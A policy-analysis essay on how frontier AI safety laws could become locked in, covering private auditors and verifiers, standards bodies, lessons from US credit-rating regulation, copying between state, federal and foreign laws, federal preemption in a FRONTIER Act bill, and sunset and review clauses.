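From 2028, large AI developers covered by the Illinois law will have to pay for an annual independent audit. People who earn a living from a rule have a reason to keep it. Political scientists use the term "policy feedback" for the process in which a policy creates groups with a stake in it and those groups then influence later policy. Paul Pierson set out the idea in 1993, before his work on increasing returns in politics.

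American tax filing is a good example. The tax code is complicated, so many people buy software to complete their returns. In 2002, an alliance of the companies that sell this software agreed to offer free filing to many taxpayers, and in return the Internal Revenue Service promised not to build a competing service. The agency's promise lasted until 2019.

A rule creates paid work, the people who do the work form organisations, and the organisations defend the rule or ask for it to be expanded. This process can fail at any step. There may be too little work to support an organisation, the workers may have equally good jobs to go to, or the companies that pay for the work may have more influence than the people who do it.

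The organisations also defend their income, which can lead them to support changes to the existing design. An auditor who checks whether a developer followed its framework would earn more if the law also required an opinion on whether the framework was adequate. Auditors might therefore welcome a stricter law but resist one that replaced them with government inspectors.

### What each group could lose

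| Group | Known size or funding | Change that would cost it most |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' compliance teams | No reliable public headcount | Government tests replace company frameworks |
| Evaluation firms | One firm, Irregular, announced $80 million in funding in 2025 | Rules move from testing models to inspecting companies |
| Would-be verification organizations | No federal licensing scheme yet | Officials do the assessments themselves |
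| Frontier Model Forum | Six member companies in May 2024 | Officials write testing methods without it |
| CAISI | Up to $10 million from Congress for 2024 | Testing moves to private verifiers |
| ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC committees | Experts nominated by national standards bodies | Regulators write their own technical rules |

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to develop shared safety practices, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. CAISI, the government's testing centre, could grow considerably. Khan (2026) estimates in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the federal draft bill of June 2026 implied funding of about $100 million a year.

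The losses in the last column are mostly conjecture. There is no clear case yet of any of these groups protecting its work by blocking a better design. The recorded opposition to California's bills came mainly from business associations that wanted fewer duties.

Compliance staff are like the typists in David's account of QWERTY, because they have spent time learning one system. But their employers decide what to lobby for, and an employer may prefer a cheaper rule even if it makes some staff redundant. Compliance staff are more likely to influence the details of a rule. When legislators ask a company how it could meet a new duty, its compliance team will probably suggest something close to what it already does.

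Evaluation firms' interests also differ. A company that sells tests of hacking ability would lose business if the law focused on corporate governance, while an accounting firm might gain. METR, which proposed the original frameworks, says it has not taken payment from AI companies for its evaluations. It has less revenue at risk than a commercial tester, though it may still be attached to an approach it helped create.

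CAISI could benefit from changing the current design. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers and suggests the government could assess them directly. FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks the security of cloud services, relies on private assessors because officials can't handle all the assessments. That reason is much weaker with so few developers. Khan also points out that there is no real pool of qualified frontier AI auditors today, so a private system would take time to build.

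A government assessor would still need people who understand frontier models, and most of those people work for the developers. Khan therefore expects some movement of staff between CAISI and industry, and criticises OpenAI's proposed federal framework for lacking safeguards such as cooling-off periods. Public funding would end assessors' dependence on client fees, but they could still share the industry's assumptions.

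In September, Saxena reported that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, had named private auditing among the ideas that both large developers and safety advocates favour. That support came before there was much of an auditing industry to lobby for it, so policy feedback cannot explain how the idea became popular, though it could help explain why the idea lasts.

### How a voluntary standard becomes a duty

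ISO and IEC, which publish international standards for industry, have run a joint committee on AI since 2017. CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, set up their own in 2021. Legislators and regulators often rely on standards for technical detail that a statute leaves out.

At ISO, a national standards body or a committee usually proposes a project. If enough members support it, a working group of experts drafts a text and revises it in response to comments. National members then vote on the draft over twelve weeks, sometimes followed by a shorter vote on the final version. ISO's usual schedules run from 18 to 36 months, and it reviews published standards at least every five years. Anthropic revised its framework four times in less than 36 months.

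The voting rules can make a published standard hard to replace. At the main vote, a draft needs support from two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and it fails if more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. If 30 countries vote on a revision, eight can block it and keep the old text in use, even if the other 22 support the change.

National bodies choose the experts, but the experts' employers usually pay for their time. Charities and university departments often cannot afford to send someone to meetings for three years, as a large company can. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in 2025 that more than half the members of the European AI committee came from companies or consultancies.

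Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, calls this kind of delegation a democratic deficit because private bodies decide, with little government oversight, how much risk is acceptable. She thinks the deficit matters less for food safety, where experts understand the risks well, than for a new technology that could affect almost every economic activity.

A voluntary standard gains legal force when a law rewards people for following it. Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, developers that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to meet the duties it covers. A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission has requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal. Developers can use another method, but they then have to show that the method satisfies the Act's broad wording, so most will probably choose the standard.

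The European committee has little direct control over frontier developers so far. The Commission's 2023 request covered high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, and the committee missed its deadline of April 2025. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can rely on the code of practice until there is a harmonised standard for those models. If the Commission requests one, the code would be an obvious first draft, and the companies and auditors already using it would have reason to keep the changes small.

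As drafted, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires compliance auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing approaches" but does not name a particular standard. Frontier AI auditing is too new to have many such approaches. The first organisation to publish a usable method could therefore have a large influence, because auditors could cite it if anyone challenged their work.

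Khan argues that the power to define benchmarks may outlast the statute. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would write the methods for measuring how much AI is speeding up its own development, but it would do so in collaboration with developers and using data they supply. If those benchmarks reflected the industry's preferences, a neutral law could become an industry regime in practice. This is a prediction, since nobody has adopted these rules yet, but the history of credit ratings makes it plausible.

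### Credit ratings in US financial rules

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. In 1936, US federal regulators barred banks from buying speculative bonds and relied on the rating agencies' manuals to identify them. In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let brokers hold less capital against highly rated bonds. It had to specify whose ratings counted, so it created a category of recognised agencies and initially accepted Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch.

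Other rules then used the same category. From 1991, for example, money market funds had to keep most of their money in short-term debt with the highest ratings. A company that wanted regulated investors to buy its bonds needed a good rating, and by then it was usually the company that paid for it. The SEC admitted few new agencies, and mergers had reduced the number to the original three by 2000.

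Credit rating agencies gave top ratings to thousands of mortgage-backed securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were eventually downgraded. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress told every federal agency to review its rules within a year and replace references to credit ratings with other standards of creditworthiness.

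Removing the ratings took longer than the review. Bank regulators adopted replacements in 2012 and 2013 that required banks to make more of their own judgments about borrowers. The SEC removed ratings from its capital rule for brokers in 2013 and from its main rule for money market funds in 2015. It did not remove them from Regulation M, which covers trading during securities offerings, until June 2023, almost 13 years after the Act.

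To make the rating agencies more accountable, the Dodd-Frank Act exposed them to legal liability as experts for ratings quoted in a prospectus, the document that describes a security to investors. The agencies then refused to let issuers quote their ratings. But SEC rules still required issuers to disclose ratings for many asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from loans such as car loans, so those issuers could not comply. Within days, SEC staff told Ford's finance company that it could leave the ratings out, and they later extended that permission indefinitely.

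Federal agencies eventually removed most of the references, but state insurance regulators, whom the order did not cover, still use ratings to set capital requirements for many bonds. In 2020 the Federal Reserve used ratings to decide which companies' bonds it could buy during the pandemic. The three largest rating agencies still issue more than 90 percent of outstanding ratings, according to the SEC's annual reports.

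The rating agencies Moody's and Standard & Poor's both said they supported removing credit ratings from regulation. But when the SEC proposed this in 2008, the trade association for investment funds opposed the change for money market funds, because it thought ratings provided a useful common minimum. Policy feedback can therefore come from a rule's users as well as from those who earn money from it. For AI, the equivalent might be companies whose customers or insurers have come to expect a favourable verification report.

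A poor credit rating could stop regulated investors from buying a bond, but neither the state laws nor the federal bill requires a favourable audit before a developer can release a model. Removing audits from those laws would therefore be easier than removing ratings was, unless insurers, large customers or government buyers had also started to demand them.

### Fathom and the case for competing verifiers

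Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that says it developed and championed independent verification for AI, thinks competition can keep the rules from becoming fixed. It supports the FRONTIER Act because the bill sets a public standard without prescribing one testing method. Verifiers would compete to improve their methods, and the government could revoke the licence of any verifier whose work failed. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likewise praises the bill for keeping detailed technical standards out of the statute.

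Hadfield developed the underlying idea, called a regulatory market, with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government decides what outcome it wants. For biological weapons, it might require that a model does not raise the risk of an attack above what is possible with non-AI tools. Private regulators work out how to test for this, and the government licenses those whose methods it considers good enough. Each developer has to hire a licensed regulator and meet its requirements.

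One licensed regulator might run laboratory trials with novices while another uses automated tests. If the automated tests proved better, the regulator using them could win clients without waiting for Congress to amend a law. Hadfield insists on several regulators, because the government could hardly threaten to close the only one. She also wants developers to keep their data when they switch regulators.

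Some of the people making this argument have a stake in it. Fathom's influence would grow if Congress adopted its model, and Ball, who proposed a similar system, was a Fathom fellow when he wrote. Clark's company would be subject to the rules. These interests don't make them wrong. Fathom also wants the government to have more power to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

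### Dependence on a few clients

The developer would choose and pay its verifier, as bond issuers choose and pay rating agencies. Hadfield acknowledges that a private regulator will want to attract clients, but argues that there is a limit, because a regulator loses its entire market share if the government finds that it has failed.

That limit works only if failure is likely enough to come to light. In an invented example, a verifier has three clients, each paying $10 million a year. If a critical report carries a 20 percent chance of losing the client, its expected cost is $2 million a year. If a lenient report carries a 1 percent chance that officials discover the problem and revoke the verifier's licence, losing it all three clients, its expected cost is only $300,000. Leniency remains more profitable until the chance of discovery reaches about 7 percent. Losing even one client would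 hurt a real verifier's business too, because the market has only about five developers.

The federal bill includes some protection against this kind of conflict. Verifiers would send their reports to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not quietly suppress a bad one. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to check a verifier's findings, which would make faulty findings more likely to be discovered. But the bill neither requires developers to change verifiers periodically nor lets an official choose the verifier, the two standard remedies Khan mentions.

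Ball's proposal contains a stronger deterrent to leniency. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. If a private regulator lost its licence, all its clients would lose that protection, so each developer would have a reason to avoid a regulator known for leniency. The federal bill gives developers no such protection, so a developer whose verifier lost its licence would mainly have to find another.

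### Many verifiers with one checklist

Several verifiers could still end up with much the same method. They would all apply to the same official for licences, follow the same minimum requirements for assessments and probably recruit from the same few developers. Ball admits that verifiers will find it hard to be both expert and independent of the industry, and suggests making staff sell their financial interests in AI companies or limiting the share of staff with industry experience.

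The bill's liability rules would push verifiers in the same direction. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. A verifier that followed its legal obligations and the Under Secretary's regulations, guidelines and recommendations could not be guilty of such misconduct. Without some protection, verifiers might refuse the work or be unable to buy insurance. But this rule would make it safer to follow an official checklist than to try a better method the guidelines do not mention.

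Hadfield's example of private regulation shows how competition can disappear. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers under the SEC's supervision. The 1938 law behind this system allowed for more than one such body, but FINRA now has a monopoly. Hadfield notes that some critics think it has come to resemble a government agency and lost the benefits of a private regulator. Unlike this system, her model requires several regulators, but five clients may be too few to support more than two or three.

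The bill would require licence applicants to explain how their tests will keep pace with technology, and would require the Under Secretary to revoke the licence of any verifier whose methods became obsolete. These provisions would make testing methods easier to revise than if they were written into statute. They would do less to keep the verification system itself open to replacement, because every licensed verifier would lose business if Congress had officials do the assessments instead.

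Section 7 of the bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number of licensed verifiers, their capacity, the barriers facing new ones and anything that threatened their independence from the AI industry. The office could recommend changes but not impose them. Its first report might come too early to be useful, because it would be due a year after the law passed, while developers would have until a year after the first licence was issued to hire a verifier.

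Later reports could reveal more by including how much of each verifier's income came from its largest client, how often it found serious weaknesses, and whether clients left after a critical report. The bill does not specifically ask for this information, but its instruction to examine threats to independence is broad enough to cover it.

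## Convergence between jurisdictions and federal preemption

Auditors, developers and officials can defend a rule more easily when other governments use it too. Frontier AI laws have grown more alike since 2024. This may be because legislators have found a good design, or only because they have copied one another. Congress could also make it hard to depart from the shared design by barring states from adding their own duties.

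### The nine texts CSIS compared

The nine texts in the CSIS comparison share four basic duties, including writing a safety framework and reducing risks. Some of this agreement comes from the choice of texts. The six state bills already followed a similar pattern. CSIS included Anthropic's proposal, rather than Google's or OpenAI's framework, because Anthropic wrote it for legislators and published it while they were debating the main bills. Substantial overlap between the proposal and the bills is therefore unsurprising.

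The texts differ in scope in four ways:

- **Who has duties.** California and New York regulate only developers, while Illinois and a Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, also place duties on outside evaluators.
- **Which models count.** In May 2026, estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI put three models above the usual American threshold of 10^26 operations, and about fifteen more above the European threshold of 10^25. The real numbers are probably higher, since developers often keep their training compute secret.
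- **Which risks count.** Only the European code includes manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.
- **How much harm counts.** Europe's bar for a serious incident is far lower than the American floors for casualties and damage.

These governments therefore agree more on procedure than on substance. California and Europe require developers to write the same kind of document, but it must cover different models and dangers in each place.

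### Why the texts agree

Governments can end up with similar rules in several ways. They may study the problem separately and reach the same conclusion, or copy each other's wording. Companies may lobby for matching laws so that one compliance system will serve everywhere, or bargain with each government in turn and win the same concessions. Agreement gives much reason to think that the shared design is right only when it comes from separate study.

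Copying is easiest to spot in arbitrary details, because separate drafters are unlikely to choose the same ones by chance. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". This threshold was meant to apply only until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. SB 1047, SB 53 and the federal FRONTIER Act bill all use the same number and phrase. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the threshold is still in use.

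SB 53's next sentence counts compute for the original training run and for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications". The U.S. House of Representatives text repeats that sentence too, almost word for word, with "substantial" in place of "material". After California set its casualty floor at 50, New York, Illinois, a Massachusetts bill and the federal bill used the same number. Nothing about AI makes 50 a more natural floor than the 100 in California's earlier draft, so the later drafters almost certainly took it from California.

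The history of outside evaluation requirements suggests that bargaining kept them out of the New York and California laws. New York's first draft included one, but legislators removed it after fierce opposition. California added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and deleted it before the final vote. The Michigan bill still has one. Legislators would be unlikely to keep proposing outside evaluation if they had studied it themselves and concluded that it was not worthwhile. The European code requires it, except for models similar to one already considered safe and for developers that cannot find qualified evaluators.

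Companies have had mixed results in seeking a single compliance system. In May 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, arguing that it risked "a fragmented regulatory environment". The governor signed it anyway, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

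Legislators have done some research themselves, but often with the same advisers. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio publicly supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the European code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice-chair of another working group on the code and co-wrote the California report.

CSIS suggests that SB 53 may have had a "lock-in effect", because the New York and Massachusetts bills quickly became more like it after its final version appeared. This shows that copying the template was attractive, but it doesn't show that states would find it difficult to leave. Illinois departed from it within a year by requiring audits.

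### China and South Korea

China issued its first rules for generative AI in August 2023, a month before Anthropic published the first company framework. The rules require providers of AI services that could sway public opinion to register their models with regulators and pass a security assessment before release (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Chinese officials chose to require checks before release without a company framework to copy, which supports the view that other legislators would have done the same even without company frameworks.

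China did not adopt the rest of the 2023–2024 safety framework design. Developers there have to satisfy regulators as well as their own standards, and the rules mainly concern content, including whether a model upholds "core socialist values". A national standard from April 2025 lists 31 risk categories in areas such as discrimination, commercial fairness and individual rights.

Some later Chinese documents look much more like the Western frameworks. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a voluntary framework covering biological threats, cyberattacks and loss of control. When a model approaches a "yellow line", the developer should add protections. Crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on further development or release.

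Zhang and colleagues describe governments as "independently reaching similar conclusions" about catastrophic risk. The Shanghai framework is weak evidence of independence, since it came nearly two years after Anthropic's and recommends LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark that Anthropic had used on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues also recommend that China make such frameworks compulsory, which shows how far China's binding rules still were from the American ones.

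South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the American and European laws. Article 32 applies to AI systems above a training-compute threshold, which the government set at 10^26 operations. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, prepare for safety incidents and report to the science ministry. But the National Assembly passed the Act in December 2024, seven months after companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks, so the Act cannot count as an independent discovery of the same design.

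### When agreement is weak evidence

Suppose legislatures choose in turn between two designs. Each has a private signal, such as evidence from its own hearings, that points to the better design 60 percent of the time. It can see what earlier legislatures chose, but not why.

The first legislature follows its own signal. The second does too, even if its signal is the opposite and the evidence is therefore evenly balanced. If both choose the same design, the third should copy them even if its own signal favors the other design, because two signals outweigh one. Later legislatures then learn nothing about the third's signal from its choice, so each of them is in the same position as the third. Economists call this an information cascade.

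The first two legislatures both choose the better design with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and both choose the worse one with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Otherwise their choices cancel out, and the next two choose as if they were the first. The chance that everyone ends up copying the worse design is therefore 0.16 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 31 percent.

If 51 legislatures each followed their own signal, a majority would choose the worse design only about 7 percent of the time. In a cascade, later legislatures copy earlier ones, so agreement among all 51 is no better evidence that a design is the right choice than agreement between the first two.

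Real legislatures differ from this model in several ways:

- They can read each other's hearing records and reports, so later ones can judge the reasons as well as the choice.
- Their signals overlap when they consult the same people. If all of them relied on one adviser who was right 60 percent of the time, they would all be wrong 40 percent of the time.
- They have more than two options, including passing no law, and they want different things.
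- They can amend a law after seeing how it works.

The overlap in advisers makes a shared mistake more likely, though the ability to read the reasons for laws and amend them reduces that risk. Illinois's audits also show that a state may follow its own judgment even when it has two similar laws to copy.

A cascade is easier to escape than lock-in because it rests on little evidence. In this example, the odds that the popular design is better are only 9 to 4. If a public study that was right 80 percent of the time favoured the other design, the odds would then favour that design, and the next legislature should choose it even if its own signal favoured the popular one. A reliable early evaluation of SB 53 could therefore matter more than its adoption by several more states.

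### Recognition clauses

A recognition clause lets a company meet one government's requirement by complying with another's. SB 53 has one for incident reports. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares it will use this route can follow the federal rule instead, but breaking that rule also breaks California's law. The clause does not extend to safety frameworks or release reports.

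It can be hard to say which of two rules is stricter. California normally allows 15 days to report an incident, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A federal rule with a single 72-hour deadline would be stricter for most incidents but more lenient for the most urgent ones. California would have to decide whether the federal rule was equivalent enough.

Similarly, developers can follow the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Such provisions make it easier to comply with several laws at once, which weakens the case for making those laws identical. But they also favour new rules that resemble the old ones. A federal system in which officials monitored models directly might detect more incidents than developers' reports do, but still not qualify as an equivalent reporting rule.

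### Federal pressure without a statute

A state that has copied another state's law can still change it later. Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, would take away that freedom, and only Congress or the courts could restore it.

Congress has not yet agreed to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission later proposed a policy statement that some of these laws conflict with federal regulation. Zhang and colleagues write that preempting the state frontier bills would generally take an act of Congress.

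The administration can still discourage states from adopting even a widely copied design. Utah's HB 286 used California's compute and revenue thresholds and would have required public safety plans and incident reports. It cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House called it "an unfixable bill" in a letter to the Utah Senate's majority leader, and it died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

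### What section 9 would stop states from adding

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would bar states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The auditing provision covers any requirement that a developer obtain certification, registration or other approval before releasing a model, if the requirement relates to catastrophic risk.

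States could still apply general laws that do not target AI developers, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases of AI systems. This preemption is narrower than that in the June draft, which would have overridden state laws on how developers build models, for a period of three years. Saxena reported that the June provision would have covered a California law requiring summaries of training data and part of another on watermarking AI content.

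The word "new" in section 9 is ambiguous. If it refers to obligations created after the bill passes, SB 53 would remain in force, but California could not strengthen it in these areas. If it refers to obligations beyond the federal ones, parts of SB 53 would also be preempted. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan said the clause was aimed at closely related state statutes and gave the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples, which supports the second reading. Under either reading, a state that found a gap in its reporting rules could not close it with a stricter duty.

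The bill's short list of catastrophic harms would limit the effect of this ban. The sections on disclosure and auditing refer to catastrophic risk, which the bill defines in terms of frontier models and those listed harms. A state could therefore argue that it was free to require tests for political manipulation, or safety reports from a company whose models all stay below 10^26 operations. The incident-reporting provision is broader and covers safety or security incidents involving any "AI model", so a state might be unable to demand incident reports even from a company that the federal law did not regulate.

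A state ban on unreasonably risky releases, like the one New York dropped, falls outside the three areas unless it requires approval in advance. Read literally, section 9 would stop New York from requiring a more detailed safety report but not from banning a dangerous release. A developer could still argue in court that such a ban conflicts with the federal scheme.

### Trahan's federal floor

The revision described in Trahan's November summary would replace this ban with "floor preemption", which would displace only weaker state laws. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues.

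The text is unpublished, so the last column below is provisional:

| Possible state law | Section 9, July version | Federal floor |
|---|---|---|
| California requires reports on every internal test that goes wrong | Barred | Allowed if more protective |
| Illinois tells auditors to judge whether safeguards are adequate | Barred | Allowed if more protective |
| A state has its own officials test every frontier model | Barred | Allowed alongside the federal duties |
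| New York bans unreasonably risky releases | Probably outside the three areas | Allowed if more protective |
| Utah requires child protection plans for chatbots | Allowed | Presumably allowed |

A federal floor would let states add to the federal design but not replace it. A state that preferred official testing to company frameworks could introduce the tests, but developers would still have to write frameworks under federal law. Someone would also have to decide which state laws were more protective than the federal one. An annual inspection by state officials might catch more or fewer problems than a private audit, and a court would have little evidence for deciding which. Judging each provision separately would probably save more state rules than judging each law as a whole, but it would leave developers with a more complicated mix of state and federal rules.

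### The case for one national rule

A frontier model is the same product in every state, and a pathogen or cyberattack can spread from one state to another. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator who wrote HB 286, opposes broad preemption but told a December panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, as Keith reported. Federal officials also have access to classified intelligence and to CAISI's testers, which a small state could not easily match. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, an announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Rep. Scott Peters contrasted the bill's uniform standards with a "fifty-state patchwork".

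The cost argument for preemption is weaker for frontier laws than for state AI laws in general. CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, of which about $561 billion is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions and covers state AI laws generally, of which CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025. By contrast, the full duties in the frontier laws apply only to large companies, which can reuse most of one state's report in another.

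Conflicting duties would be a better reason for uniformity. Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, told the same panel that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the information they can collect or keep to do it. Frontier laws could conflict similarly if one state required developers to publish test results that another required them to keep secret for security reasons. No such conflict is evident among the three laws so far, partly because legislators copied from one another.

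Preemption could also be acceptable in exchange for a stronger federal law. The July bill would give the government emergency powers and require outside judgments of adequacy for the largest developers. None of the three states has either provision. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal frontier safety framework yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because it overrode so much state law. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, objected in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft would turn existing state protections from a minimum into a maximum. Both objections are weaker against Section 9 because it is narrower, though states would still lose the power to add audits and reports.

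That power matters more if states try different approaches instead of all copying California. Illinois has added audits, and CSIS reports that Virginia and Connecticut enacted versions of the independent verification model before the June draft included it. Congress has been borrowing ideas that states tried first, and section 9 would end state experiments with audits and verification.

Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, proposed at the December panel that Congress match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts. Companies would still face extra duties in some states. Congress could reduce duplication by combining a federal floor with a recognition clause that let a developer file its federal report in every state and add only what a stricter state required.

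## Sunset, review and revision clauses

Legislators can include clauses in a law that make its design easier to revise or abandon later. These clauses differ mainly in who has to act to change a rule and what happens if nobody does.

### Who must act

| Device | Who must act | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The legislature, to keep the rule | The rule ends |
| Mandatory review | An official, to report, and then usually the legislature | The rule stays |
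| Delegated power to amend | A regulator | The rule stays |
| Reference to a fixed edition of an outside standard | The legislature or regulator, to adopt a newer edition | The old edition still applies |
| Reference to the latest edition | The standards body | The last edition still applies |
| Developers' own updates | The developer | The framework stays the same |

An expiry provision, usually called a sunset clause, ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. If a divided or busy legislature does nothing, the rule lapses, whereas under a review or revision clause it stays in place.

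A mandatory review requires an official to re-examine the rule, but the official may recommend no change, and the legislature may ignore any recommendation. A delegated power is quicker because a regulator can change the rule without a new statute, but its usefulness depends on how much authority the legislature has given the regulator.

References to outside standards can become outdated too. When a US federal agency incorporates a published standard into its regulations, only the edition it names becomes binding, and the agency must issue another rule to adopt a later one. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration adopted many industry standards in the early 1970s and was still enforcing some long after their publishers had replaced them. Referring to whichever edition is current solves that problem, but it lets a private committee change people's legal duties.

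SB 53 and the federal FRONTIER Act bill call for developers to explain how they incorporate recognised standards and best practices. Neither specifies an edition of any standard, so the content of the requirement can change as practice does. At present, though, best practice mostly means what existing company frameworks contain.

Developers can revise their own frameworks fastest of all, and can weaken them as easily as strengthen them. Anthropic weakened its framework in February 2026 by dropping its promise to pause.

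### The clauses in each law and bill

| Instrument | Clause | Who must act | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yearly recommendations on three definitions, from January 2027 | Department of Technology, then the legislature | Definitions stay |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Yearly report and power to write regulations | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Rules stay |
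| Illinois SB 315 | Framework must explain how the developer will update it; yearly audit recommends improvements | The developer | Framework stays |
| EU AI Act | Power to amend the compute threshold | European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | 10^25 stays |
| EU AI Act | General evaluation every four years | Commission, then Parliament and the Council | Act stays |
| EU code of practice | Reassessment of the framework at least every 12 months after a model goes on the market | The signatory | Framework stays, but the signatory breaks a commitment |
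| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Three-year expiry of most frontier provisions | Congress, to renew them | They lapse |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Yearly recommendations on definitions and gaps in legal powers | CAISI's director, then Congress | Definitions stay until expiry |
| FRONTIER Act bill, July 2026 | Yearly review of the rules for frameworks | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Rules stay |
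| FRONTIER Act bill, July 2026 | Review of coverage thresholds at least every two years | The Under Secretary, who can only raise them | Thresholds stay |

California's review covers the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine whom the law applies to. The first report is due by 1 January 2027. The department could recommend a different compute threshold or a different kind of threshold. The statute does not direct the department to consider whether duties should start before release or whether someone other than the developer should judge adequacy, so the review is mostly limited to which developers the law applies to.

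The European Commission has more power over its threshold. Article 51 of the AI Act lets it raise or lower the figure of 10^25 operations and add benchmarks without a new Act. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them opposes it, whereas a sunset clause would usually end the power unless they renewed it. Changing the duties still requires the ordinary legislative process.

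### The expiry dates in the June draft

The June discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) set separate three-year expiries for CAISI, the transparency duties, the independent verification system, and the preemption of state laws. It set no end date for the whistleblower protections. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office published an official summary, but the only expiry it mentions is that of preemption, so someone who read only the summary would have thought the developers' duties were permanent.

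The three years were shorter than they look. If Congress had enacted the draft on 1 January 2027, it would have worked like this:

- **By 1 January 2028.** Large developers must publish frameworks and hire verifiers. CAISI's first recommendations are due by the same day, with at most about six months of incident reports to draw on.
- **By 1 January 2029.** The second set of recommendations is due, after a year of experience with the main duties.
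- **1 January 2030.** The provisions expire, and the third set falls due.

Congress would have had one report on how the duties worked in practice, and a year to read it, hold hearings and pass a renewal. That is very little time, given that Congress has yet to pass a frontier AI law.

If Congress had missed the deadline, the federal duties and the preemption would have ended together. If they had not repealed their own laws, California, New York and Illinois could then have enforced them again, which would have limited the damage from the lapse.

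The separate clauses also allowed Congress to renew one part without another. Renewing preemption alone would have freed developers from the federal duties while keeping the state duties suspended. The transparency section contained a second expiry, for the Commerce Department's power to write regulations. If Congress had extended the section but overlooked that clause, developers would still have had duties, but the department could have made only minor corrections to the regulations.

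Having preemption and the safety duties expire together would have given supporters of the duties a political advantage. Companies that wanted to keep preemption would have had to return to Congress, and supporters could have insisted on renewing both. Broadband Breakfast reported that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states still opposed the three-year freeze in a letter of 16 June, warning that the tech industry would use it in court to strike down state measures.

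### What the July bill kept

The FRONTIER Act was a stand-alone bill drawn from this broader draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Its sponsors kept none of the draft's expiry dates. In the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, only the Secretary's emergency orders expire automatically. The preemption of state law is narrower than in June but has no end date.

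According to Keith, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia criticised a three-year preemption provision at the December panel, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The three-year term comes from the June draft. His objection applies more strongly to the July bill, which has no expiry date, because a state barred from adding to its reporting rules would stay barred until Congress changed the law. Trahan's revised text is unpublished and could still include an expiry date.

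The bill relies on regulators to keep the rules current. The Under Secretary must issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment, review them at least once a year and update them where necessary. This power is useful because it covers the substance of frameworks, including how developers set thresholds and decide on internal use. The Under Secretary could tighten those requirements without waiting for Congress.

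The power over coverage is much narrower. The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for training compute, revenue and AI spending, but not lower them. Yet it also requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold where it best captures the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise the compute threshold, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they need less compute for the same result.

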